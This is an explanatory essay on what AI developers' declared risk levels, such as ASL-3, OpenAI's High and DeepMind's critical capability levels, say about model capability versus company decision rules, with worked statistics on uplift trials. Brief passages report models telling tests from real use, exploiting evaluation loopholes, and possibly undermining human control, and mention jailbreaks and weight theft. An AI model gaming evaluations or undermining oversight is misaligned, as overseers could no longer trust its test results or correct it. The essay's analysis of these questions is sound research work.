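# Declared AI risk levels: how much reflects capability and how much reflects company policy

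## What a declared risk level says

AI developers rate their most capable models for danger, and several of them publish the result. Anthropic applies a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) to some of its Claude models. OpenAI treats some models as "High" capability in biology and chemistry, or in cybersecurity. Google DeepMind reports whether a Gemini model has reached a "critical capability level" (CCL). Each company wrote its own scale and decides for itself where its models fall on it.

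Two models can have different declared levels, or designations, because their capabilities differ or only because their developers decided differently, and nobody can tell which from the labels alone. If one model carries ASL-3 or High and another does not, the first may be more capable of helping someone do harm, as most readers will assume. But the two may also be about equally capable, with different decisions made by their developers, or by one developer at two different times.

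### From threshold to safeguards

The levels come from frontier safety policies, the documents in which developers set out how they will handle models that could contribute to a catastrophe. "Frontier" means the most capable models of the day. The policies in force in 2025 center on a promise that if a model has a certain ability, the company will have certain safeguards in place before releasing it. The company describes this ability, called a capability threshold, in advance. Deployment safeguards make it harder for users to misuse the model, and security safeguards make it harder to steal its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. A thief who has the weights can run the model without any of the company's protections.

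Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company first checks whether a new model is "notably more capable" than the last one it tested in full. A model qualifies if there has been a fourfold rise in effective compute (a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms) or six months' worth of new techniques for getting more out of a model. A model that qualifies goes through a comprehensive assessment. Staff write up the findings in a Capability Report, and the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the model is far enough below the threshold to stay under the ordinary protections.

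Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results first and makes recommendations, which the company's leadership can approve or reject. A model rated High needs safeguards before release, and one rated Critical, the next level up, also needs them during development. OpenAI calls the decision that a model has reached a threshold a "holistic judgment" based on all the evidence, so no test score sets the level automatically.

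Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) adds an earlier stage by giving each critical capability level (CCL) an alert threshold, a test result indicating that the model may reach the CCL before the next round of testing. When a model reaches this threshold, the company assesses how close the model is to the CCL and draws up a response plan.

The designations of 2025 that drew most attention concern biological weapons. The companies word the relevant thresholds as follows (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear):

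- Anthropic, CBRN-3: the model can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain CBRN weapons and deploy them.
- OpenAI, High: the model can give "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and so enable them to create known biological or chemical threats. The comparison is with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021.
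- Google DeepMind, CBRN uplift 1: the model can "significantly assist a low-resourced actor with dual-use scientific protocols", enough for a substantial increase in that actor's ability to cause a mass casualty event. "Dual-use" means useful for both peaceful and harmful ends.

The wordings differ and change over time. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has a successor to CBRN-3 that covers only chemical and biological weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages".

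### Capability, safeguards and remaining risk

People take a declared risk level to describe at least three things: what the model can do, which safeguards the developer has switched on, and how much risk remains with those safeguards working. Any of these can change without the others changing. The companies' labels also describe different things, since High refers to a capability and ASL-3 refers to a group of safeguards. Anthropic also used "ASL" for models until October 2024, according to its policy's changelog, so the phrase "an ASL-3 model" follows the older usage.

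Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 before determining whether the model's capabilities required that standard, and it reserved the right to remove or adjust the protections if the model turned out to be below the threshold. The only certain change was to the protections, all of which a company could also apply to a weak model. Under the older standard, ASL-2, Anthropic trained its models to refuse dangerous requests and defended the weights against opportunistic thieves. ASL-3 added classifiers, separate programs that read the model's inputs and outputs in real time and block a narrow class of weapons-related material. It also added wider monitoring, a bounty for people who find ways around the classifiers, and more than 100 security controls. One of these controls limits the rate at which data can leave the company's secure systems. Because the weights are so large, a thief would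 need a long time to copy them out at that rate.

The same capability could also get weaker safeguards in a later year because of what other developers release. If another developer releases a model at High without comparable safeguards, the world is already more dangerous and OpenAI's own safeguards can reduce less of the total risk. OpenAI then allows itself to lower its requirements, provided that it says so publicly, judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stays more protective than the other developer. Google DeepMind likewise says it may adjust its recommended security levels if a model can do little more than other widely available models.

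Developers assess remaining risk separately. OpenAI's Safeguards Report, which is distinct from its report on capabilities, includes an estimate of the risk of severe harm that would remain if the model were released as planned. The company defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A model just above a threshold could have well-tested filters, while another just below it could be protected by refusals alone. The first would have the higher level, but someone with bad intentions might well get more help from the second.

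Anthropic also did not design the stronger safeguards to remove all risk. The ASL-3 deployment measures are meant to stop "universal jailbreaks", methods that reliably get long chains of weapons-related help out of a model. They are not meant to stop tricks that work only in particular cases, or to withhold single facts that anyone can look up. The security measures do not cover state programmes that specifically target the company.

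### Uplift, and how developers test for it

All three thresholds concern uplift, which is how much better people do a task with a model than with other resources alone. For example, if one in ten attempts at a laboratory procedure succeeds with ordinary resources and two in ten succeed with a model, the model has doubled the success rate. The result depends on what counts as ordinary resources. OpenAI's baseline is the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind's is a world without generative AI. A tester who compares the same model with last year's chatbot will find less uplift than with either baseline.

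Nobody can run this experiment to completion for a weapon, so developers use substitutes, such as asking experts. For its Gemini 2.5 Deep Think model, Google DeepMind had eight internal and seven external specialists work through attack scenarios with the model. It then surveyed them on how much more likely a motivated attacker would be to succeed and how much time the attacker would save. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) reports that the experts disagreed about the baseline likelihood of a successful attack, but estimated substantial uplift over web searches in some parts of the process. These estimates are useful as informed opinion, but the exercise did not test any novices.

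A set of exam questions is a cheaper substitute. Google DeepMind says in the same document that the questions cover knowledge that is necessary, but not sufficient, for causing severe harm. A bad score is therefore more informative than a good one, because a model that cannot answer is less likely to be dangerous, while a model that answers well may or may not be able to help a beginner complete the practical work.

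Whatever the test, an ordinary public model will often refuse to answer properly because its developer trained it to decline dangerous questions. Low scores would then reflect refusals rather than a lack of ability. Testers therefore use a helpful-only model, a version trained not to refuse. Anthropic justifies this on security grounds. It assumes that attackers may jailbreak a model or steal its weights, so the tests should measure what the model can do without its safety training.

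Elicitation is the effort to bring out a model's best performance through careful prompts, extra training, or software that lets the model use tools and work in many steps. Better elicitation raises scores without any change in the underlying model, so OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model might do in the world. Scores can also overstate a model's ability. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) notes that a model that can browse the internet may find a test's answers online and earn a score that its own reasoning would not have produced.

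### What the Virology Capabilities Test asks

Several developers use question sets from SecureBio, a group that works on pandemic prevention. The best known is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). In SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, one of the group's virologists explains how the test was made. Each question describes an experiment, often with an image, and the test-taker has to work out what went wrong or what to do next. A young researcher would take this sort of problem to a more experienced colleague.

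SecureBio recruited virologists with at least a year of graduate-level research experience (the average was almost six years), and 68 of them contributed more than 500 questions from their own laboratory work. Other experts reviewed and edited each question without knowing its author. The team then removed the questions that non-experts could answer with a web search. That left 322, of which 221 include an image. The questions cover virology methods with dual-use potential and some closely related ones. SecureBio left out general molecular and cell biology and a small amount of virology it judged too hazardous.

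SecureBio set a human baseline by giving expert virologists subsets of the questions that matched their declared areas of competence. They averaged only 22.1%. The answer key records what a few virologists agreed was the right way to solve each problem, so the score measures how often one expert, working alone, reaches that shared answer. It does not mean that virologists fail at four-fifths of their laboratory work. SecureBio interprets the result as showing that individual experts are worse than it had expected at finding the consensus, and that AI models, which had begun to pass the median expert in 2024, are surprisingly good at it. SecureBio also noticed a few cases in which models consistently disagreed with the key, and it has begun to wonder how far expert answers can serve as a standard.

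One objection to treating VCT scores as evidence of uplift to novices is that a person needs considerable expertise even to ask such detailed questions. SecureBio partly accepts this, but replies that tutorials, manuals and the same AI models can bring a beginner to the point of getting stuck, and that the test covers the places where virologists expect people to get stuck. The reply is reasonable, but it rests on argument rather than a trial with beginners. SecureBio also stresses that the VCT does not measure hazard as such, since every technique in it is a standard method in daily beneficial use.

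Readers also need to check which questions a developer used. OpenAI reported ChatGPT agent's results on 350 unpublished virology questions from SecureBio, on which humans averaged 40%. Google DeepMind tested Deep Think on an earlier, single-choice version of the VCT. A score of 42% is nearly double the human baseline on the published VCT but only slightly above the baseline on OpenAI's set.

### The biological designations of 2025

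Four announcements between May and August 2025 made these levels widely known:

- May: Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, without a finding that the model needed it.
- July: OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology and chemistry, as a precaution.
- August: Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the alert threshold for CBRN uplift 1, left open whether it had reached the CCL, and added safeguards.
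- August: OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High in biology and chemistry.

Each of these designations starts with a test score. The developer then applies a decision rule, which turns an uncertain score into a conclusion about the threshold. Drawbacks and benefits also affect the decision. Anthropic acknowledged that its classifiers take extra computing power and sometimes block legitimate questions, but it also wanted to practise with the protections before it needed them. Readers then infer from the declared level what the model can do. That inference is sound only to the extent that the difference between two levels comes from the scores rather than from the rule or the developer's interests.

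## How the burden of proof turns one score into different levels

A test score is an estimate. Different questions or better prompts would produce a somewhat different score, so a model that scores close to a capability threshold could be on either side of it. The developer needs a rule for these cases. The rule's effect depends mostly on the burden of proof, meaning which conclusion someone has to show before the level changes.

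With a rule-out rule, the developer has to show that the model is below the threshold. The level applies unless the upper bound of the estimate (the highest value still plausible given the evidence) is below the threshold. With a rule-in rule, the developer has to show that the model has crossed the threshold, and the level applies only if the lower bound is above it.

### One test, two cut-offs

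In an invented example, two developers use the same test and agree that a model becomes dangerous at 60 points. Their scores have a standard error of 10 points, so a measured score typically misses the true one by about that much. Each developer wants 95% confidence in what it has to show, so each uses a one-sided 95% bound, which lies 1.645 standard errors (about 16 points) from the measured score.

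The rule-out developer can clear a model only if its score plus 16 is below 60, so it declares the level at scores of about 44 or higher. The rule-in developer declares the level only if the score minus 16 is above 60, which requires a score above about 76.

| Score | Lower bound | Upper bound | Rule-out developer | Rule-in developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 24 | 56 | no level | no level |
| 45 | 29 | 61 | level | no level |
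| 60 | 44 | 76 | level | no level |
| 75 | 59 | 91 | level | no level |
| 80 | 64 | 96 | level | level |

If a model scores between 44 and 76, the first developer declares the level and the second does not. The first developer can therefore declare the level for a model that scores 45 while the second does not declare it for one that scores 75, although the model that scores 75 is very probably more capable.

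The distance between the two cut-offs is about 3.3 standard errors, so more precise testing narrows it. With four times as many questions, the standard error would fall to 5 and the cut-offs would move to about 52 and 68. With a standard error of 20, they would be about 27 and 93. A rule-out developer that wants to avoid the level therefore has a reason to test thoroughly, because a more precise estimate clears more models, while a rule-in developer with the same aim benefits from a less precise test.

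Adding questions reduces only sampling error. It does not settle whether a written test measures what a novice could do in a laboratory. That uncertainty is probably larger than the sampling error in most real designations, and nobody knows how to calculate a standard error for it. In practice, the upper and lower bounds therefore depend partly on judgment, and two careful teams could set them differently.

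### Choosing the cut-off by cost

The 95% in the example is a statistical convention. A developer could instead decide how much confidence it needs by weighing how bad each of its two possible mistakes would be.

Let p be the probability, in the developer's view, that the model has crossed the threshold. Let F be the cost of putting safeguards on a model that did not need them, which includes extra computing, blocked legitimate questions and lost customers. Let M be the cost of leaving the safeguards off a model that did need them. If the developer declares the level, its expected loss is (1 − p) × F. If it does not, the expected loss is p × M. Declaring is the cheaper choice when

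p × M > (1 − p) × F, which rearranges to p > F / (F + M).

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the developer should declare once p passes 50%. If a missed danger is 20 times as bad as needless safeguards (M = 20F), the cut-off is 1/21, or about 5%. That is almost the same as the rule-out rule in the example, because if the developer had no opinion about the model before the test, failing to clear it with 95% confidence means that p is above 5%. By the same arithmetic, the rule-in developer acts as if needless safeguards were 19 times as bad as a missed danger. Few people would defend that ratio for biological weapons. It makes more sense for a scientist announcing a discovery, who mainly worries about being wrong in public.

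Now suppose that two developers look at the same evidence and agree that p is 10%. They also agree on how much harm the model could do. For the first, M is 20F, so the cut-off is about 5% and it declares the level. The second sells mainly to biologists, so needless filters cost it four times as much. Its M is only 5F, which raises the cut-off to 1/6 (about 17%), and it does not declare the level.

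F also falls once a company has built its filters, because extending them to the next model is cheap. This lowers the cut-off, so a less capable model may get the level. M depends on whose losses the developer counts. Most of the harm from an attack would fall on people outside the company, so a developer that counted only its own losses would use a smaller M and declare the level later.

The formula makes at least one important simplifying assumption, that the safeguards are fully effective. If they would prevent only half the harm, the developer should use half of M, which raises the cut-off in the first case from about 5% to about 9%.

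Developers do not publish anything like F and M. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the written safety policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it will accept, and many thresholds rely on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition. Stelling and colleagues point out that a company that states no risk tolerance still implies one through its choice of safeguards, but outsiders then have trouble examining it. The scores cover only written policies, and actual practice could be better or worse.

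### The rules in the developers' policies

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025, is the clearest rule-out rule, and it was in force when the company released Claude Opus 4. It required Anthropic to show that a model was "sufficiently far below" each threshold. If Anthropic could not show this, it promised to "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold".

The showing had four parts:

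- a convincing account of the main ways in which someone could use the model to do harm
- tests that gave strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills
- attempts to draw those skills out with the resources of a realistic attacker
- an informal forecast of how much further training and elicitation would raise the results before the next round of tests

The forecast makes the rule stricter than the one in the example. A model that is safely below the threshold today can still fail, because outsiders might improve it over the following months with widely available techniques. If the example included a forecast, the rule-out developer would have to start declaring at some score below 44.

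In a footnote, Anthropic anticipated that there might be "a substantial period" in which models were "not demonstrably close" to a threshold but it still could not rule out the risk. It would use the stronger safeguards in that case. A model can therefore be designated ASL-3 under this policy without anyone having shown that it is near the threshold. This was the case with Opus 4, whereas Anthropic had determined that the ASL-3 standard was unnecessary for the model before it, Claude Sonnet 3.7.

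Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, relied on tests specified in advance, with a sixfold buffer. In October 2024 the company replaced these tests with a duty to make an affirmative case, arguing that fixed tests can miss new risks or be stricter than the real threshold. It also admitted that the science of testing was too immature to determine how large the buffer should be. A model with the same scores could have received different levels from Anthropic in 2023 and in 2025.

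Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025, in force when the company released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, has two cut-offs, an alert threshold and a higher critical capability level (CCL). Models "reaching a CCL" go through the full process for deployment safeguards, which includes a written safety case that a governance body must approve. On its face, this second step is a rule-in rule. If the alert threshold in the example were 45 and the CCL 60, a model scoring 50 would set off the alert without anyone claiming it was dangerous.

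Google DeepMind's response to an alert varies a lot. It may only run more tests if the model is still far from the CCL, or it may put deployment on hold if the available safeguards are inadequate. It may also move the alert threshold when progress is fast. A reader who knows that a model reached the alert threshold therefore knows something about its scores but little about what the company did next.

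The same framework has a second set of CCLs for deceptive alignment, the risk that an AI system deliberately undermines human control. The burden of proof is part of how these levels are defined. A model reaches the first one when its reasoning is good enough that, without extra safeguards, Google DeepMind "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". So, depending on the CCL, "reached a CCL" can mean that a model has an ability or that the company could not show it to be harmless.

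OpenAI's High looks like a rule-in standard, since the definition requires "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices. But OpenAI judges holistically, so it can treat a model as High without having shown that it gives such help, as it did with ChatGPT agent. OpenAI can therefore use either burden of proof under the same policy, and a reader has to check the announcement to learn which one it used.

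For biological risks, companies in 2025 came closer to requiring that danger be ruled out than these wordings suggest. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes several companies adding safeguards to new models because testing "could not rule out" meaningful help to novices. At least for that risk and that year, these companies were similarly cautious even though their policies were worded differently.

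### Anthropic's change of approach in 2026

In early 2026, one of Anthropic's thresholds concerned models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. In February, Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but wrote that confidently ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". The company still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. Its policy would have required a similar analysis if the model had crossed the threshold, so Anthropic did some of the work that goes with the level without declaring that the model had reached it.

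Two weeks later Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect. Crossing one of its capability thresholds no longer leads to a numbered level with a fixed list of controls, an approach Anthropic had come to see as "overly rigid". Instead, a developer whose models cross a threshold should make "a strong argument" that the danger is under control. For known biological weapons, the developer has to show that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the model or stealing its weights. Anthropic recommends these standards to the whole industry but does not promise to meet them alone, and it has dropped its earlier pledge to hold back models without adequate safeguards. It still uses "ASL-3" as the name for the protections on existing models.

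Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report on all its public models every three to six months. For each type of threat, the report has to cover the models' capabilities, the safeguards and the remaining risk. It also has to discuss whether Anthropic believes it has crossed a threshold and why the benefits justify the risk.

Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to show that a model without safeguards lacked an ability, whereas under version 3.0 it has to argue that the risk is acceptable with the safeguards working. It can argue this even for a model that is clearly dangerous without safeguards, if the safeguards are good, so whether the model has crossed the threshold is only one part of the case.

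### CB-1 and CB-2

Version 3.0 has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which Anthropic calls CB-1 and CB-2 in its documents on individual models. CB-1, the successor to CBRN-3, concerns known weapons. Anthropic plans to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 for models that cross it.

CB-2 concerns new weapons. In February 2026 Anthropic defined it as the ability to "significantly help" threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert support, to make weapons that could do damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. Version 3.3 of the policy changed the definition on 26 May, so that a model now crosses CB-2 if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is the main barrier to developing such weapons.

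Anthropic defines this in terms of a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes. With the model, the team could do everything from design to dissemination that would require one of the world's few hundred top specialists if only the best AI models of 2023 were available. The weapons could have consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse.

The May revision lowers the damage threshold to the scale of COVID-19, far below what the February wording required. It also raises the level of help required, since a model must now replace a missing specialist rather than just provide significant help. A model that halved such a team's working time but left it dependent on a specialist could meet the February definition but not the May one. The new wording gives testers a clearer question, but a finding of "not crossed" after 26 May is not directly comparable with an earlier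 one.

Anthropic's findings so far differ between the CB-1 and CB-2 thresholds. It judged CB-1 "likely crossed" for Claude Mythos Preview, according to *CB Threat Models* in hugobowne's notes on the system card. The model gave specific, actionable information that saved even experts substantial time. With safeguards in place, Anthropic still rated the catastrophic risk in this category "very low but not negligible". For the later Claude Mythos 5, gentic.news' *Anthropic's CB-2 Gap Shows Biorisk* reports that Anthropic found CB-1 met and CB-2 not met, and introduced protections in response to both. Anthropic also concluded that Claude Mythos 5.1 could not replace the specialists described in CB-2. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* found that this conclusion rests mostly on exercises in which people tried to get weapons-related help from the model. The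 model fell short in strategic judgment, expert-level ideas and well-calibrated technical advice.

"Likely crossed" is more informative about a model's ability than ASL-3 was in 2025. It means the probability that the model has crossed the threshold is above one half, whereas ASL-3 meant that the developer couldn't rule this out, so the probability could have been 10% or 90%.

The August 2026 Risk Report came out after the revision of CB-2. It rates the risk from new weapons as low, with "substantial uncertainty", according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). A low rating with that much uncertainty would have been hard to reconcile with version 2.2, under which substantial uncertainty about a threshold was a reason to act as though the model had crossed it. In version 3, the rating can be low despite the same uncertainty because it also depends on the safeguards and on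 how likely an attack is.

gentic.news objects that gaps in measurement now push findings towards "not crossed", and proposes intermediate warning levels to correct this. The objection holds for any rule whose default answer is no, as the rule-in developer with the vague test showed. Warning levels would work much like Google DeepMind's alert thresholds. Anthropic has dealt with part of the problem by protecting against the CB-2 threat before finding that a model poses it. The cost is that an outsider can no longer tell from the protections what the company found.

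### What readers lose and gain

Under version 2.2, an outsider could ask whether Anthropic had ruled out a threshold, and knew which requirements followed if it had not. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that this was the levels' main value to people outside the company, because Anthropic had to keep its word or admit that it had not. thezvi adds that a company that only has to convince itself can always find a safety argument if it wants one enough. This criticism of the new system is fair, but it also applies to the old one, where Anthropic judged its own case too. The company has more discretion now because it weighs a whole argument rather than a single claim about capability.

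Anthropic concedes that one developer's idea of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's", and says third parties should eventually decide whose arguments are adequate. Until they do, a "low" from Anthropic has no fixed relation to the levels that OpenAI or Google DeepMind declare. The companies' lists of risks also differ. Anthropic has no threshold for cyberattacks, which thezvi notes are a core test at both OpenAI and Google.

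A rating of remaining risk can also change for reasons unrelated to the models. In rud.is's reading, the rating for known weapons got worse in August after Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its filters. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) dates the gap from May 2025 to April 2026. The worse rating did not mean that the models had become more capable.

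In return, readers get a fuller account, because a Risk Report covers all of the company's public models at once and assesses capability, safeguards and remaining risk separately. As a result, it has probably become easier to compare two Claude models, although comparing a Claude model with a Gemini model has become harder.

### How much caution is too much

The main argument for precautionary rules, as in the cost formula, is that a missed danger may be far worse than an unnecessary filter. This argument is stronger when the harm is irreversible. Aviation became safe partly by learning from crashes, but Stelling and colleagues doubt that AI developers can do the same when a first accident could be global. A company also cannot recover stolen weights, whereas it can later remove filters it turns out not to need.

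Low scores have also become weaker evidence of safety. Bengio and colleagues report that models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so developers could miss dangerous abilities before release. If tests miss a dangerous ability, a rule-in developer would treat the model as safe by default.

Caution also has drawbacks. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments that applies to companies too. Acting too early can entrench measures that do not work, and waiting for conclusive evidence can leave people exposed. Needless filters hinder biologists with legitimate questions every day, while the benefit is uncertain.

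Another objection is that if a developer can never rule a threshold out, every new model gets the level, and the level no longer helps identify which models are dangerous. Suppose a company releases ten models, three of which have really crossed a threshold. If its tests can clear only two of the other seven, eight models carry the level. A model picked at random from these eight has a 38% chance of having crossed the threshold, compared with 30% for one picked from all ten. If the tests can clear none, all ten carry the level, and knowing that a model carries it leaves the chance at 30%.

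Anthropic is close to this position with ASL-3. thezvi expects the new policy to put those protections on essentially all of Anthropic's future models. The problem gets worse when models get top marks on a test, because the result then sets no useful upper bound on their ability. According to rud.is, this has happened with Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research, and the company is now less confident in its low rating for that risk.

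The level can get safeguards in place without distinguishing between models, but that does not defend it as a description of the model. A better defence is that, under a strict rule, the absence of the level is more informative. In the example, a model without the level must have scored below 44 if its developer uses a rule-out standard, but could have scored anything below 76 under a rule-in standard. Once no model can be ruled out at the lower threshold, the next one up can start to distinguish between models, as CB-2 has begun to do for Anthropic.

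That works only while the company can still test for the higher threshold. The newest automated test for CB-2 that MCNAIR knew of dates from May 2026 and covers RNA sequence design. To judge whether a model has reached CB-2, Anthropic relies mostly on experts who watch where the model fails.

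## Claude Opus 4 and ASL-3: the evidence and the decision

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 and, alongside it, the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 under ASL-2. It gave both models the same tests and judged them under the same policy, so the levels should follow capability here if they do anywhere. They do to a fair extent, but Anthropic was more lenient with Sonnet 4's borderline scores than with Opus 4's, and it had decided to put the stronger safeguards on its next top model before it knew whether that model would need them.

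Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), its published report on how it tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic designed most of its tests to rule out that a model had reached a threshold. Tests that could show a model had reached one have a higher bar and typically involve trials with people. In this round, Anthropic wanted to rule out ASL-3 for Sonnet 4 and ASL-4, the next level up, for both models. For weapons, ASL-4 concerns substantial help to state programmes.

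The company tested several snapshots of each model, saved at different points in training. The executives who set the level saw the highest score any snapshot reached, whereas the published figures mostly describe the final model. The executives may therefore have relied on somewhat higher scores than the public has seen.

### The planning trial

The most direct test was a trial in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, and the other groups could also use a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Anthropic hired the participants through two outside companies, SepalAI and Mercor, and the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a rubric covering the key steps. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compares seven developers and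 lists a trial of this kind only for Anthropic.

The control group scored 25% ± 13% on average. People with Opus 4 scored 63% ± 13%, or 2.53 times the control score, and people with Sonnet 4 scored 42% ± 11%, or 1.70 times. Every plan, including those written with Opus 4, contained critical failures.

By Anthropic's thresholds, uplift of up to 2.8 times would keep the risk acceptable, and uplift of 5 times or more would add significant risk. Opus 4 was within the acceptable range, but Anthropic concluded that the result was "sufficiently close that we are unable to rule out ASL-3". With a control score of 25%, uplift of 2.8 times would mean an average score of 70%, which is 7 percentage points above the Opus 4 group's average.

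The lines come from an analysis of a different kind of trial. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* explains that they describe "real-world" uplift, where people also need materials, equipment, hands-on skill and persistence. Anthropic applied similar lines to written plans to be conservative, since it's easier to improve a plan than someone's chances in a laboratory.

This borrowing may also explain an oddity in the upper line. Ho and Berg (2025) point out in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, written for the research group Epoch AI, that 5 times a 25% baseline would be 125%. If scores stop at 100%, the largest possible ratio in this trial was 4. Anthropic also states the upper line as a "raw uplift" of 0.8, without defining the term. Ho and Berg suggest that it could mean the gain divided by the assisted score, which is equivalent to 5 times the baseline.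 If it means the difference between the two scores, the assisted group would have needed to score 105%.

No result in the trial could have crossed the upper threshold, a fivefold increase, unless the scale runs past 100%. The trial could therefore clear a model or leave its status open, but it could not show that the model was dangerous by this criterion. A fivefold increase is quite possible in a real-world trial, where almost every unaided novice would fail (from 1% to 5%, for example).

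For the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic had also set a simpler criterion in advance. An average of 80% in the assisted group would indicate ASL-3 capabilities, and an average below 50% would suggest that people were getting several key steps wrong. Anthropic did not list this criterion for the May trial, but Opus 4's 63% would have fallen between the two thresholds.

### How precise the ratios are

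The ratios are uncertain because there were so few participants, and Anthropic does not define the "±" in its results. It could be a standard deviation, which describes how far individual participants typically were from their group's average, or a 95% limit on the average itself. If it is a standard deviation, the averages are much more precise, because the average of nine people's scores varies only a third as much as one person's score (one divided by the square root of nine).

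An approximate 95% interval for the ratio of two averages A and C can be calculated from their 95% margins, a and c. The uncertainty on a logarithmic scale is

u = √((a/A)² + (c/C)²),

and the interval runs from the ratio divided by e^u to the ratio multiplied by e^u.

If the figures are standard deviations and each group had nine people, a standard deviation of 13 points gives a standard error of 4.3 and a 95% margin of 8.5 points. For Opus 4, u is about 0.37 and e^u about 1.44, so the interval runs from 1.8 to 3.6. If the figures are already 95% limits, the margins are 13 points, u rises to 0.56, and the interval runs from 1.4 to 4.4. The same steps give the intervals for Sonnet 4.

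| Model | Measured ratio | Interval if ± is a standard deviation | Interval if ± is a 95% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 | 2.53 | 1.8 to 3.6 (contains 2.8) | 1.4 to 4.4 (contains 2.8) |
| Sonnet 4 | 1.70 | 1.2 to 2.5 (below 2.8) | 0.9 to 3.0 (contains 2.8) |

Assuming eight or ten people per group instead of nine moves the ends of the intervals by no more than about 0.1. Fieller's method, which is more exact for ratios with an imprecise denominator, raises the upper ends, to as much as 5.4 for Opus 4 on the second reading, but it does not change which of the four intervals contain 2.8.

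Although the measured ratio for Opus 4 was below 2.8, a developer that has to show that uplift is below that level could not have done so with this trial, whether the figures are standard deviations or 95% limits. For Sonnet 4, the trial is enough only if the figures are standard deviations.

The first reading, that 13 points is the standard deviation, is probably right. If 13 points were the 95% limit for nine people in the control group, their scores would have a standard deviation of about 20 points around an average of 25%. That is possible, but the scores would have to be very lopsided, since nobody can score below zero.

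Besides sampling error, the grading rubric also affects the measured uplift. Anthropic first reported uplift of about 2.1 times for Sonnet 3.7. After Deloitte updated its rubric, Anthropic reported 1.53 times for the same model. The ratio fell by more than a quarter with no change in the model, while the 2.8 threshold did not change. If the old rubric had raised Opus 4's ratio in the same proportion, the result would have been about 3.5, well above the acceptable range. This is a rough guess, because a new rubric may not affect every model equally, but the choice of rubric could plausibly have determined whether Opus 4 was above or below the threshold.

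Sonnet 4's result of 1.70 may be too low because the people in its group used an earlier snapshot that Anthropic says was "likely less capable" than the released model. Anthropic planned more testing but did not expect it to change the determination.

The trial ranks the two models fairly well, even though it cannot show whether Opus 4's ratio is above or below 2.8. The Opus 4 group scored 21 points higher than the Sonnet 4 group, and this comparison doesn't depend on the control group, whose low and variable scores account for most of the uncertainty in the ratios. The 95% interval for the difference is about 10 to 32 points on the first reading and 4 to 38 on the second. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, though part of it may come from the weaker snapshot.

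### The other tests

Anthropic set a threshold for most of its other biological tests, though for the expert sessions it relied on a written assessment.

| Test | Anthropic's threshold | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form virology, task 1 | rule out below 50%, rule in above 80% | 83% | 55% |
| Long-form virology, task 2 | rule out below 50%, rule in above 80% | 72% | 63.5% |
| Bioweapons knowledge questions | 27 of 33 at expert level or better | 17 | 17 |
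| Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) | expert average of 22.1% | above | above |
| LAB-Bench, four tasks | human level on all four | human level on three | close to human level on three |
| Evading DNA synthesis screening | a workable design that also evades screening | not reached | not reached |
| Expert red-teaming | experts' written assessment | substantially more risk in some steps | some improvement, too little to increase harm |

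In the long-form virology tasks, the model works through a realistic process for acquiring a pathogen, designing the workflow and writing laboratory protocols. Anthropic developed the tasks with SecureBio, Deloitte and Signature Science. Each score is the best of five attempts, so it shows what a model can do with several tries rather than what it usually does.

Opus 4 scored 83% on the first task, above the score Anthropic set for ruling ASL-3 in. Anthropic wrote only that the results on the two tasks increased its level of concern, and it still said it had not determined whether the model had crossed the ASL-3 threshold. One score above the rule-in level was evidently not enough. That is defensible, since other tests gave evidence against ruling ASL-3 in, and the improvement on this task came mainly from designing molecular sequences rather than from laboratory protocols. But a reader who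 saw only the test's thresholds would have expected a firmer conclusion.

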